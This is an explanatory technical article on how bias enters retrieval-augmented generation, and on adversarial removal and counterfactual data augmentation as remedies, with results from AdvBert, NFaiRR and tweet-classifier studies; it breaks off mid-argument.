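# Adversarial learning and counterfactual data augmentation against bias in retrieved material

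## How bias enters retrieved material, and the two defences

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Researchers introduced the technique under that name in 2020. Developers now use it where answers have to rest on recent, private or specialised material, as in AI search engines, company chatbots and medical assistants. RAG reduces invented facts, but it also makes the answer depend on which passages the search returns. The search can favour one group of people or one side of an argument even when every sentence it returns is true.

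Two families of training methods address this problem. Adversarial learning trains a model against an opponent. Counterfactual data augmentation trains or prompts a model with copies of a text that differ from the original in one attribute, such as a person's gender.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a woman types into an AI search tool: "Should my 80-year-old father still be driving?"

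The tool can only search its corpus, the collection of documents behind it. In this case, the corpus might be several million web pages, cut into passages of a few hundred words. Newspapers report crashes but not uneventful trips, so the corpus is probably biased on this subject before anyone searches it.

The next component is the embedder, a model that turns the question and every passage in the corpus into vectors. A vector is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system retrieves the passages, say ten, whose vectors are nearest to the question's. Bias can enter here in two ways. The embedder may place "80-year-old" so close to texts about frailty that passages about driving tests aren't retrieved. It may also favour certain passages whatever the question, because of their length or style. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) likewise distinguishes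 biases in the match between question and document from biases in how the embedder encodes the document. It also reports that no technique for improving the question dealt with all of these biases. This is to be expected, since rewording a question doesn't change the documents' vectors.

Many systems then add a ranker, a model that scores each of the ten passages for relevance to the question and keeps perhaps the best five. Rankers learn from examples of what people judged relevant or clicked on, so they pick up those people's preferences as well as their sound judgments. If readers click on crash stories, those stories move up and a dull page on how to book a driving assessment drops out of the five.

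Last, the language model receives the question and the five passages and writes the answer. The model also has biases from its training, which may reinforce or counteract those in the passages. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, note that the language model, embedder and corpus can each skew the output towards certain perspectives or identities. They also link the embedder's bias to the answer's bias in an equation covered in a later section.

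*Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes newer systems in which the model itself decides when to search, reads the results and searches again. Bias in the first set of passages can then shape the next query.

### Slant and factual error

Google's AI search summaries once included the statement that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama. The system had retrieved a book chapter title that posed the idea as a rhetorical question. Anyone who checks the claim will catch this factual error.

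Slant is harder to catch. If all five passages about older drivers are accurate reports of real crashes, a fact-checker would pass every one, and the daughter would still come away with a lopsided picture. Statistics can mislead in the same way. Older people tend to drive less, so crashes per mile and crashes per licence holder can both be correct and leave quite different impressions. The fault lies in the selection, and seeing it requires a comparison, perhaps with a wider set of passages or with the same question asked about someone else. People often disagree about what the right selection would have been, so researchers mostly measure a proxy for slant, such as how often a model picks the stereotyped answer. Their findings depend a good deal on which proxy they choose.

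The slants in the cases that follow are of four kinds.

- **Unequal representation of groups.** A search for "skilled driver" returns mostly passages about men, or passages about women appear mainly where the subject is parking.
- **Political selection of facts.** An article in favour of compulsory retesting describes crashes; an article against it describes pensioners stranded at home. Both are true. Researchers who study news call this informational bias.
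- **Preference for a type of source.** The retriever scores a passage higher because of who or what wrote it. Some retrievers, for example, favour machine-written text over human text with the same content.
- **Confirmation of what the asker already believes.** If the daughter types "Why are old drivers so dangerous?", the nearest passages will tend to be those that share her premise, because sharing it makes them similar to the question. When the premise is false, slant shades into error.

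### Does retrieval make answers more biased?

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) answered yes in *No Free Lunch*, an early and much-noticed study. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, giving each model five retrieved documents per question. They varied the share of biased documents in the corpus from none to all. The published version, by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), added four open models.

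In one task, the model reads a US student's record and predicts whether the student scored high or low in a reading exam. The biased documents were records altered so that every girl had a high score and every boy a low one. Without retrieval, the rates at which Qwen3-8B predicted high scores for girls and boys differed by about 6 percentage points. The gap was 18 points when a fifth of the records were altered and 45 when all of them were. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gap never rose above 2 points.

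Unaltered records also widened Qwen3-8B's gap, to 12 points, and Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that even clean documents do harm. That interpretation is open to doubt because their clean documents were the real exam records. Girls outscore boys in most reading exams, so a model that used the records well would predict some gap.

Their question-answering task uses BBQ, a benchmark of short stories about two people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the story leaves out who did what, and the right answer is "not known". A second version supplies the missing fact. Of 1,046 test questions, GPT-4o gave biased answers to 220 without retrieval, 360 with biased documents, and still 330 with documents cleaned of bias. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 224, 340 and 354, so it did slightly worse with the cleaned documents than with the biased ones.

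Bias in the documents, then, did not cause most of the damage. Hu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes a model more likely to give a definite answer instead of "I do not know", and that the definite answer is often the stereotyped one. In one of their examples, a parent is deciding whether to lend a car to their child or to their elderly mother, and the model is asked who was reckless. Without retrieval, the model answered that this was not known. After receiving five cleaned documents, it answered "the elderly mother". In one of those documents, an elderly parent got the car because the daughter had a history of drinking and driving, and in another, a son got it because the elderly father had such a history. As evidence about old people, these two documents cancel out.

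However, Hu and colleagues built the documents from BBQ itself, by joining stories to their answers, and for the clean set they used only stories that settle the question. Every clean document therefore ends with a person or group as the answer, never "not known". Five of these in a row closely resemble worked examples of how to reply. Ordinary web pages do not have that form, so the rise from 220 to 330 may reflect this corpus more than retrieval in general.

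*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) examines how the parts of a RAG system affect the social biases in the text it produces. The published version (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2026) also uses the BBQ benchmark. The study tested various language models in English, Japanese and Chinese on four categories of bias (gender, race, age and religion), and controlled how much stereotyped content each document collection held. The answers often amplified the documents' bias significantly, even where the model itself had little bias. Because of that control, the result concerns deliberately slanted documents rather than those a search normally returns.

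The effect of ordinary text is much less settled. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped sentences, with and without passages from Wikipedia or a simulated web search. Llama 3 8B agreed with 5.9% of the sentences without passages, 15.2% with web pages chosen by keyword matching, and 25% with web pages chosen by an embedder. Changing only the retriever therefore made a difference of about ten points. The larger models agreed less often when given the embedder's pages. Llama 3 70B's agreement fell from 5.9% to 4.7%, and that of GPT-4o mini, which had done so badly on the BBQ documents, fell from 29.8% to 22.6%.

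No strict replication of either BBQ study seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest follow-up is *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, in which Parihar and Cheng (2026) object that earlier experiments relied on documents of a sentence or two. They retrieved 250-word passages, five at a time, from Wikipedia articles and a large crawl of the web, and scored Llama 3 8B on three standard sets of stereotype tests. Retrieval lowered the model's overall bias score from 2.72 to 2.33 with the Wikipedia text and 2.31 with the web text. Nine of ten types of bias fell, while bias about social class rose. In the experiment with web pages, the same model's agreement with stereotypes had quadrupled. The two teams used some of the same test sentences but measured different things with them, which may be enough to explain the opposite results.

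When Parihar and Cheng then told the model to reason step by step before answering, retrieval made the score worse instead of better. The score was 2.77 without retrieval, 3.41 with Wikipedia text and 3.53 with web text. The leading models of late 2026 routinely reason this way, so this is the more relevant half of the experiment. But the evidence is thin, because the results come from single runs and are reported mainly for one small model from 2024.

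Models given stereotyped text usually seem to produce more stereotypes. Whether everyday retrieval increases or reduces bias depends on the model, the text and the measure of bias, and nobody can predict which it will do.

Hu and colleagues also tried cleaning the documents. They had models write chat replies from a corpus of only toxic dialogues, and scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. Filtering the corpus lowered GPT-4o mini's average from 0.062 to 0.051 with one commercial moderation tool and 0.055 with another, both still worse than without retrieval. A written instruction to avoid bias worked better, bringing the average to 0.034. Having a language model summarise the passages first also helped, apparently because the summaries left out the offensive parts. These methods work on toxic text, which a filter can recognise, but a filter would let through five accurate crash reports,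 so there is still a case for changing the models themselves.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word covers two quite different ways of training.

Adversarial removal trains a model against a classifier that reads the model's internal representations. A ranker, for example, turns each passage into an internal representation, a list of numbers, before computing a relevance score. The classifier learns to predict from those numbers whether the passage is about a man or a woman. Meanwhile, the ranker learns both to score relevance well and to produce numbers from which the classifier predicts poorly. If the training succeeds, the ranker has little information about gender left to base its scores on.

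In adversarial training on inputs, an opponent outside the system finds or writes passages that make the system fail, such as a fluent paragraph containing the wrong answer. The opponent may be a person, a program or another language model. The system then trains on these passages, paired with the right answers, until it answers correctly despite them.

People confuse the two because both set one party against another during training, and because authors often call either one "adversarial training". For example, Zhou and colleagues list it last, after data filtering, among the techniques for making language models trustworthy, without saying which they mean. Security researchers also use "adversary" for an attacker who plants documents in a corpus but has no part in the training.

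Removal requires labels for the attribute so that the classifier can learn it, but nobody has to decide what the unbiased answer would be. Training on inputs requires a correct answer for every misleading passage. Questions of fact have one, but there may be none for a question like "Should my father still be driving?" when it is asked over five true but one-sided passages. Success with one method also doesn't guarantee success with the other, since a ranker with no trace of gender in its representation can still rank a false passage first.

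### Counterfactual copies

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) needs no opponent. Someone takes a text, changes one attribute, keeps the rest, and adds the copy to the training data:

*The surgeon picked up his instruments.*
*The surgeon picked up her instruments.*

If most surgeons in the original text are men, a model trained on it can learn to predict gender from the word "surgeon", and the reverse. Once every such sentence has a gender-swapped copy, neither predicts the other, because both versions occur equally often. When the data is used to train a ranker, both versions carry the same relevance label, so the ranker learns to give them the same score.

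Counterfactual swapping also works outside training. A developer can add swapped copies of the retrieved passages to the prompt to reduce bias, or test for bias by asking the same question once about "my father" and once about "my mother" and comparing the answers.

Counterfactual data augmentation requires someone to specify what the changed copy of a text should say. For gender, a list of word pairs handles many cases, though it will eventually introduce errors, such as changing a father's prostate operation into a mother's. When a journalist has chosen an article's facts to suit one party, there is no list of words to swap, so whoever writes the counterfactual has to decide which facts the other side would have chosen.

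## A ranker trained to ignore gender

Adversarial removal came to search in 2021, when Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl applied it to ranking in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*. They retrained two small rankers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, against a classifier trained to detect signs of gender in the rankers' internal representations. They called the retrained rankers AdvBert. The models are very small by today's standards, but the design is simple enough to follow in full, and researchers still use the paper's test questions and bias measure.

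For the test question "how important is a governor?", the ordinary ranker's second result called the governor "he". The question doesn't specify a gender, but a language model that writes its answer from the top few passages may well repeat the pronoun. AdvBert moved that passage to eighth place. It ranked the ordinary ranker's first and third results, which don't mention the governor's gender, second and third.

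### Encoder, relevance head and adversary

In a BERT ranker, an encoder, f, turns the question and one passage into a single vector, z. A much smaller relevance head, g, scores the passage by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in z. AdvBert adds a second head, the adversary h. This two-layer network uses z to estimate the probability that the pair is gendered, meaning that its wording leans towards one sex.

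The adversary only separates gendered text from neutral text, not male text from female text, so the training doesn't directly stop the ranker from preferring male passages to female ones.

Each training example consists of a question q, a relevant passage d⁺ and an irrelevant passage d⁻. The ranking loss, L_rank, is zero once the relevant passage outscores the irrelevant one by a fixed margin, and it grows as the passage falls short. The adversary's loss, L_adv, is small when the adversary gives the right label a high probability. The training problem is then:

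min over f and g, max over h: L_rank(q, d⁺, d⁻) − L_adv(q, d⁺) − L_adv(q, d⁻)

The adversary affects only the subtracted terms, so it maximizes the total by predicting well. The relevance head affects only the ranking loss. The encoder affects all three terms, and training pushes it to help the relevance head and hinder the adversary.

Standard training software moves every parameter of a model downhill on a single loss, which doesn't suit a contest. AdvBert gets round this with a gradient-reversal layer, a device from 2015 work on adapting models to new kinds of data. The layer sits between z and the adversary. When the model makes a prediction, the layer passes z on unchanged. When training sends corrections back in the other direction, the layer multiplies them by −λ before they reach the encoder. The adversary therefore changes in the direction that improves its guesses, and the encoder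 changes in the direction that spoils them. With a step size η, the change to the encoder is:

−η (gradient of L_rank − λ × gradient of L_adv)

At λ = 0, this is ordinary ranker training. A larger λ removes more gender information but may also remove information the relevance head needs. Rekabsaz and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.8.

The adversary's labels come from a word count. A pair is labeled gendered if its neutrality score, explained below, is less than 1. The published description mistakenly calls these pairs neutral. The error wouldn't affect training, because the adversary has two classes and swapping their names doesn't change the loss.

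The balance of the labels matters much more. About 79% of the training pairs were neutral, so an adversary could be right that often by always answering "neutral". Such an adversary learns little about gender, so its reversed corrections remove little gender information from the encoder. To balance the labels, Rekabsaz and colleagues kept all the gendered pairs and drew an equal number of neutral ones at random. They started from rankers that already worked, trained the adversary alone with the rest frozen, and then trained all three parts together.

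They had also tried a simpler method, deleting the gendered words from questions and passages, but it brought no improvement. Gendered passages probably differ from neutral ones in other ways too, such as telling stories about individuals, and a ranker can favour passages with those traits even without the pronouns.

### Scoring a list for neutrality

The word list behind the neutrality score has 158 entries for each gender. They include words such as "she", "her", "he" and "man", and first names that belong to one sex in at least 75% of US births. A passage with no more than one such word has a neutrality of 1. For any other passage, the score depends on how the gendered words divide:

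neutrality = 1 − |female share − ½| − |male share − ½|

A passage with six female words and four male ones has shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so its score is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. A passage with only male or only female words scores 0.

NFaiRR (normalised fairness of retrieval results) extends this to a ranked list. It adds up the neutrality scores of the top ten passages, dividing each by log₂(1 + position) so that higher positions count for more. It then divides the total by the highest total that any ordering of the 200 candidate passages could reach. Suppose the governor passage scores 0 and the other nine passages in the top ten are neutral. NFaiRR is then 0.86 if the governor passage is second and 0.93 if it is eighth. By coincidence, these values are close to the larger ranker's averages before and after its retraining.

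Rekabsaz and colleagues also computed the expected score for a random ordering of the 200 candidates. A ranker that ignores gender should score close to this, as long as relevant passages are no more gendered than the rest.

The questions come from MS MARCO, a public collection of Bing searches and 8.8 million passages in which people have marked relevant answers. For an earlier study, *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) paid crowd workers to pick out searches that don't refer to any gender, which left 1,765. For AdvBert, two researchers marked the ones where slanted results would be socially harmful, and agreed on 215. One is "when do babies start eating whole foods", where results addressed to mothers would support the idea that feeding children is women's work.

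### Results on the 215 questions

In this test, utility means how high the relevant passages rank. The main measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. If that passage always ranked fifth, MRR would be 0.2.

| Ranker | NFaiRR | MRR | Share of gap to random ordering closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, ordinary | 0.852 | 0.188 | – |
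| Two layers, AdvBert, most neutral | 0.915 | 0.149 | 66% |
| Two layers, AdvBert, compromise | 0.888 | 0.180 | 38% |
| Four layers, ordinary | 0.854 | 0.216 | – |
| Four layers, AdvBert, most neutral | 0.931 | 0.160 | 82% |
| Four layers, AdvBert, compromise | 0.900 | 0.215 | 49% |
| Random ordering | 0.948 | – | – |

The last column gives each gain in NFaiRR as a fraction of the gap between the ordinary ranker and the random ordering. At its most neutral, the larger AdvBert closed about four fifths of that gap and lost a quarter of its MRR. An older, simpler neural ranker in the same test had an MRR of 0.170, so AdvBert lost most of BERT's improvement over that ranker.

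The compromise versions look much better. Rekabsaz and colleagues saved 20 versions of the model for each value of λ, 80 in all for the four-layer ranker, and chose among them with a formula that weighs NFaiRR against utility. The chosen version of the larger ranker closed half the gap with almost no change in MRR, and two other measures of utility rose slightly. They made each choice on four fifths of the questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, in rotation, so no version was scored on the questions used to choose it. Repeating this on another corpus would still require similar questions with marked answers.

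The rankers had two and four layers, while the standard versions of BERT have 12 and 24. The experiment treated gender as binary. It did not generate answers from the ranked lists, and a neutral ranking does not necessarily lead to a neutral answer. NFaiRR also does not measure whether a newly trained classifier could still predict gender from z.

### How the questions were picked

Another problem with the yardstick is that every ranker in the test scored surprisingly far below the random ordering. Even BM25, a keyword-matching formula not trained on clicks, scored only 0.786.

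The likely explanation is how Rekabsaz and Schedl chose their questions. They ran seven rankers on the test part of MS MARCO and, for each ranker, took the questions whose top ten results leaned furthest towards men or towards women. Crowd workers then sorted these questions. The 215 questions are therefore ones for which these rankers, including BM25, had already produced unusually gendered top tens. The other 190 candidates for each question were not selected this way, so some of the gap between 0.786 and 0.948 would appear even if the rankers had no lean towards either gender.

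A second test set supports this explanation. It has 30 questions from a 2019 research competition, which nobody had picked for their gendered results. BM25 scored 0.984 on them, against 0.987 for the random ordering. The two ordinary BERT rankers scored 0.967 and 0.974, and AdvBert raised those scores to 0.986 and 0.988. So the BERT rankers seem to have had a bias of their own, which AdvBert removed, but it was very small on questions like these.

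The selection also means that almost any change to a ranker will tend to raise its NFaiRR on the 215 questions, since it replaces some of the passages that got those questions selected. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested ten other neural rankers on the same questions without debiasing and found NFaiRR between 0.88 and 0.91. The paper normalised the measure a little differently, which added about 0.02 to BM25's score. Even with that subtracted, the best of these rankers came close to the 0.900 of AdvBert's compromise version. Nine of the ten had a higher MRR.

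This doesn't mean AdvBert's gain is illusory, because random changes to a ranker would lower its utility along with the bias, and the compromise version kept its utility. But the share of the gap closed (49% or 82%) probably overstates the share of real gender bias that the training removed.

### What a word list can grade

AdvBert's training labels and its NFaiRR evaluation use the same word list. A ranker trained this way may learn to avoid passages with the listed words and the features that go with them, and this will raise its NFaiRR score. For a search on how to look more senior at work, a passage that recommends growing a beard presumably contains no listed word. The adversary would therefore not be trained to treat it as gendered, and NFaiRR would count it as neutral.

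Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, checked the neutrality score against human judgment. Three crowd workers labelled each of 893 MS MARCO passages as leaning male, leaning female or neutral. The passages came from the results for 40 questions, half of them from the 215. The word count agreed with the majority label on 78% of the passages, but calling every passage neutral would have scored 71%. On another collection, written to contain stereotypes, the agreement was 57%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 on the first collection and 0.27 on the second.

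According to Mousavian and colleagues, the word count misjudges a passage about a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother", who had trouble managing her son's hair. The passage counts as fully neutral because its male and female words balance, even though it is about a boy. It is debatable whether a case report about one boy is biased, and the crowd workers agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.58 on a scale similar to kappa. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, did better than the word count. Given one example, it matched the crowd workers' majority label on 82% of the MS MARCO passages, with a kappa of 0.57.

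The errors can change which ranker looks fairer. On 20 of the 215 questions, the rankers BERT and TinyBERT had almost the same NFaiRR, 0.950 and 0.949, well above BM25's 0.903. By the human labels, however, TinyBERT had the largest gap in prominence between male and female passages, at 0.071, compared with 0.054 for BM25 and 0.040 for BERT. Twenty questions is a small sample, but a developer would use NFaiRR to make this comparison.

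NFaiRR also scores each passage separately, a weakness that better word lists would not fix. Abolghasemi and colleagues compare two lists of results for a search for the best football player. One contains only passages about men, and the other mixes passages about men with passages about women. Both score 0 because each passage is about only one gender. NFaiRR gives higher scores to lists whose passages don't mention gender or balance it within each passage. It would not help a developer who wanted women governors to appear alongside men, and an AdvBert that worked perfectly would treat a passage about a woman governor exactly like one about a man.

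A different measure can reverse the order of the rankers. Rekabsaz and Schedl had used a signed measure, which in its simplest form is the share of the top ten passages that contain male words minus the share that contain female words. On the 1,765 questions, the difference was 3.9 percentage points for BM25 and 5.6 for a standard-sized BERT ranker, and they concluded that neural rankers intensify gender bias. A year later, with NFaiRR and the 215 questions, BM25 was among the most biased rankers and BERT the least. Abolghasemi and colleagues also computed NFaiRR on the larger set and again found BERT (0.779) more neutral than BM25 (0.723), so the change of questions is not the main reason for the reversal. Both results can be right, because BERT's lists may contain fewer gendered passages overall while those that remain lean further towards men.

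Neither measure shows whether the ranker itself is sensitive to gender. To test that, Abolghasemi and colleagues swapped the gendered words throughout the collection, turning "he" into "she" and "son" into "daughter", and compared each ranker's top ten before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, BM25 scored 0.973 and BERT 0.951 on the 215 questions. BERT was therefore slightly more sensitive to gender, although it returned more neutral lists. The test may miss some bias, because a word like "nurse" may carry an association with women that swapping gendered words doesn't change. It still comes closer than NFaiRR to measuring what AdvBert is trained to do, but they did not test AdvBert.

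### Later methods on the same benchmark

The debiasing methods that followed have mostly dropped the adversary.

*Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty to the training of an embedder. Each batch of training questions is split by whether the passage that users clicked leaned male or female. The penalty grows when the embedder ranks the clicked passage above other passages more decisively for one group of questions than for the other. Fairness here means treating male and female passages equally, whereas AdvBert pushes gendered passages down.

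In the four-layer model, the difference between the groups fell from 0.043 to 0.000, while recall (the share of relevant passages that reach the top ten) dropped from 0.429 to 0.365. The signed word-count measure improved for the top five and got slightly worse for the top ten. In the two-layer model, the reported 80% reduction in the difference between the groups was from 0.005 to 0.001, so there was almost nothing to reduce. Li and colleagues did not run AdvBert, though people sometimes compare its results with these. These results come from 126 of the 1,765 questions, not from the 215, and don't include NFaiRR.

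A direct comparison came a year later in *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (Heuss, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), which left the ranker as it was and adjusted its scores afterwards. The method first estimates how uncertain each score is by varying the weights of the ranker's last layer within plausible limits and recording how far the score moves. It then raises the score of every fully neutral passage by a chosen multiple of that score's uncertainty, lowers the score of every other passage in the same way, and sorts the list again. Passages therefore change places mainly where their scores were uncertain.

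| Method, on the 215 questions | NFaiRR | nDCG, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four-layer ranker | 0.858 | 0.26 |
| AdvBert, as re-run by Heuss and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty-based, mild | 0.938 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty-based, strong | 0.970 | 0.23 |

The right-hand column gives nDCG, a measure of utility that counts every relevant passage in the top ten and gives more weight to those ranked higher. The adjusted scores beat AdvBert on both measures and required no retraining.

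The re-run also casts doubt on AdvBert's compromise version. Heuss and colleagues used the original code, but none of their settings kept utility close to that of the ordinary ranker, and they found the effect of λ hard to predict. They describe varying only λ, whereas the compromise version was chosen from 80 saved versions, so reducing bias with little loss of utility may have depended on that search.

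The success of their own method is also less impressive than it looks, because the method raises passages with a neutrality score of 1, and NFaiRR rewards lists with high neutrality scores near the top. The strong setting scored above the random ordering's 0.948, so the adjusted ranking favours text that doesn't mention gender rather than ignoring gender. Uncertainty also mattered less than you would expect from the method's name. When they moved every score by the same fixed amount instead, the results for the top ten were nearly as good, though the difference grew further down the list.

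Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, dealt with a practical nuisance of AdvBert, which is that every strength of debiasing needs its own trained model. They inserted small gates after each layer of a language model. A gate multiplies each number in the representation by a value between 0 and 1, and a dial, s, sets how far it can close:

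gate(x) = 1 − log₂(s + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

At s = 0 the gate is always 1 and the model behaves as it did originally, while raising s to 1 turns the formula into the standard sigmoid curve and applies the debiasing at full strength. A search engine could raise s for "how to become CEO" and leave it at zero for questions about pregnancy, where users need results about women. On AdvBert's benchmark, Masoudian and colleagues, including Rekabsaz and Schedl, report more than twice the utility of earlier methods at the same level of fairness. The team still trained the gates against an adversary for text classification, but for search they replaced the adversary with a penalty computed from the neutrality scores.

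The question sets were still in use in late 2025. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, built a ranker on a language model that represents each word as a weighted mix of several "sense" vectors. They found the two senses in which pairs like "he" and "she" differ most, and halved the weight of both when the ranker scored passages. On the 1,765 questions, the signed measure for the top ten, again based on a word list, fell modestly from 4.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Ranking quality also fell slightly, with MRR on the general MS MARCO test dropping from 0.334 to 0.325.

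### Why neutrality costs relevance

Nearly all of these methods lose some utility as the bias score improves, partly because good answers sometimes mention men or women. Rekabsaz and colleagues took each finished ranking and moved to the top the passages that people had marked as relevant. This raised NFaiRR by 0.006 for the ordinary four-layer ranker but lowered it by 0.014 for AdvBert at its most neutral. The relevant passages were more gendered than the ones AdvBert had put first, so the last steps towards neutrality had probably pushed some good answers down.

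There may also be a mechanical reason. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied why five small embedders score the male, female and neutral versions of a passage differently. They copied internal values from the run on one version into the run on another and checked when the score moved toward that of the first version. In most of the models, the difference passed through a few attention heads in the last two layers. Attention heads carry information from one word of a text to another. The heads involved here also respond to matches between words in the passage and words in the question.

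When Chen and colleagues switched the heads off, the gaps between versions generally shrank, but some of the largest remained. In those cases, the neutral word also appeared in the question, as with "when is a partner too tall?" Replacing "partner" with "wife" in a passage adds gender, but it also removes a word that matches the question. If one component handles both gender and word matching, suppressing gender there will tend to damage word matching too. Chen and colleagues used a different set of questions and did not examine AdvBert, so its losses may have other causes. However, they cite earlier work that found similar multi-purpose heads in a ranker that, like AdvBert, reads the question and passage together.

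The corpus also limits how far a ranker can reduce bias without losing relevance. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that selects passages for a RAG system to maximize relevance while keeping bias within a fixed bound. The trade-off was sharper for gender than for politics because the available passages about gender leaned male. If most of the relevant passages about governors use "he", a ranker can make the list neutral only by preferring less relevant ones.

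## What adversarial removal leaves in the representation

A ranker's internal representation may still encode gender even when its rankings are neutral. A more direct check is to freeze the trained encoder and train a new classifier to predict the attribute from its output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this check in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, on tweet classifiers trained with the same gradient reversal that AdvBert used three years later. Their adversary ended up close to chance, but the new classifier beat chance in every experiment.

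### Recovering race, gender and age from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. In the larger one, an algorithm had estimated each author's race from location and wording. They kept the tweets whose estimates were more than 80% certain and sorted them into African-American English and Standard American English, as stand-ins for Black and white authors. The other collection came from 436 people whose gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over) annotators had determined from LinkedIn profiles.

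The encoder's two main tasks had no obvious link to these attributes. They were to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji (sentiment) and whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg first deleted the emojis and user names, and they balanced the data so that blind guessing would be right half the time on any label.

A small recurrent network, of a kind common before BERT, turned each tweet into 300 numbers. The adversary and the new classifier, called the attacker, had the same design, a network with one hidden layer.

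| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary | Main-task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the experiment on sentiment and race, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time and the attacker did so 56.0% of the time. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%. For gender, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

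Much of the surviving racial signal was dialect. Attacker classifiers consistently detected it in tweets such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". These tweets used rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers did no better than guessing. Training may have adjusted the representations of rare words too seldom to remove their racial associations.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised its weight λ, and trained up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting points. For race, five adversaries worked best, reducing the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, with sentiment accuracy at 63.8%. With ten adversaries, or with λ at 5, the encoder failed to learn sentiment at all. No setting was best for every attribute, and combining the changes didn't help.

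In another experiment, one racial group wrote most of the happy tweets, so sentiment was correlated with race. This is closer to search, where relevance and gender are often correlated. The attacker's accuracy in predicting race was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Enlarging a single adversary increased the leakage.

### Does the signal carry over to new data?

An attacker may learn patterns that are peculiar to one sample. If several women in a collection happen to tweet about the same television show, the show's name predicts gender in that collection but perhaps nowhere else. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested for this by repeating the gender and age experiments and applying the trained attackers to other text.

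On tweets by authors held out of the training data, the attackers were still slightly better than chance, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. For gender, they scored 52.6% on tweets from 100 other people and 50.7% on a third Twitter collection. Results on hotel reviews and social media posts were near or below 50% for both attributes. The exception was age on blogs, at 55.1%.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak was specific to the original sample and wouldn't bias the model's decisions on new text. But their attackers also failed on new text when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. For age, accuracy fell from 67.9% on the held-out tweets to about 50% or 51% elsewhere. Removal therefore can't explain the failure, and Barrett and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also didn't train new attackers on the new text, and such attackers might have detected age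 in blogs from different words.

The researchers didn't retest race, which had leaked most. But the race labels came partly from the wording of the texts, so any encoder that reads that wording will tend to keep information that predicts the labels.

A signal confined to one sample can still do harm in a search engine, because that sample is the corpus the engine searches. A ranker that has learned a quirk of that corpus will apply it to the same passages in search after search.

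### Why a beaten adversary proves little

An adversary with 50% accuracy shows that one network can't predict the attribute at one point in its training, but a more capable network might. For gender, using an adversary with 8,000 hidden units reduced the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%, so the original adversary was probably too weak.

For race, a larger adversary didn't help. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and trained on the same tweets, so the gap in their performance must come from how they trained. The adversary has to learn while the encoder keeps changing, and the encoder only has to encode the information in a form the adversary can't yet detect. The attacker trains on a fixed encoder and can be trained for as long as necessary.

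An attacker might still recover the attribute because the encoder hides it only in the tweets used for adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training attackers on 90% of those tweets and testing them on the rest. The attackers still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, which rules out that explanation here, though it could apply to another model.

If a classifier can recover a protected attribute from a representation, the attribute still leaks, but a failed attempt doesn't prove it is gone, because the classifier may be too weak. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that a suitable classifier could still partly recover protected attributes after earlier removal methods, including adversarial retraining of a whole language model.

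### What independence would guarantee

If removal did succeed completely, nobody would have to test every score that a system might compute from the representation. The argument runs as follows:

1. The representation z has the same distribution for passages about men as for passages about women.
2. The score s depends on the passage only through z, so s = g(z) for some function g.
3. The score therefore has the same distribution for both groups: P(s > t | man) = P(s > t | woman) for every threshold t.

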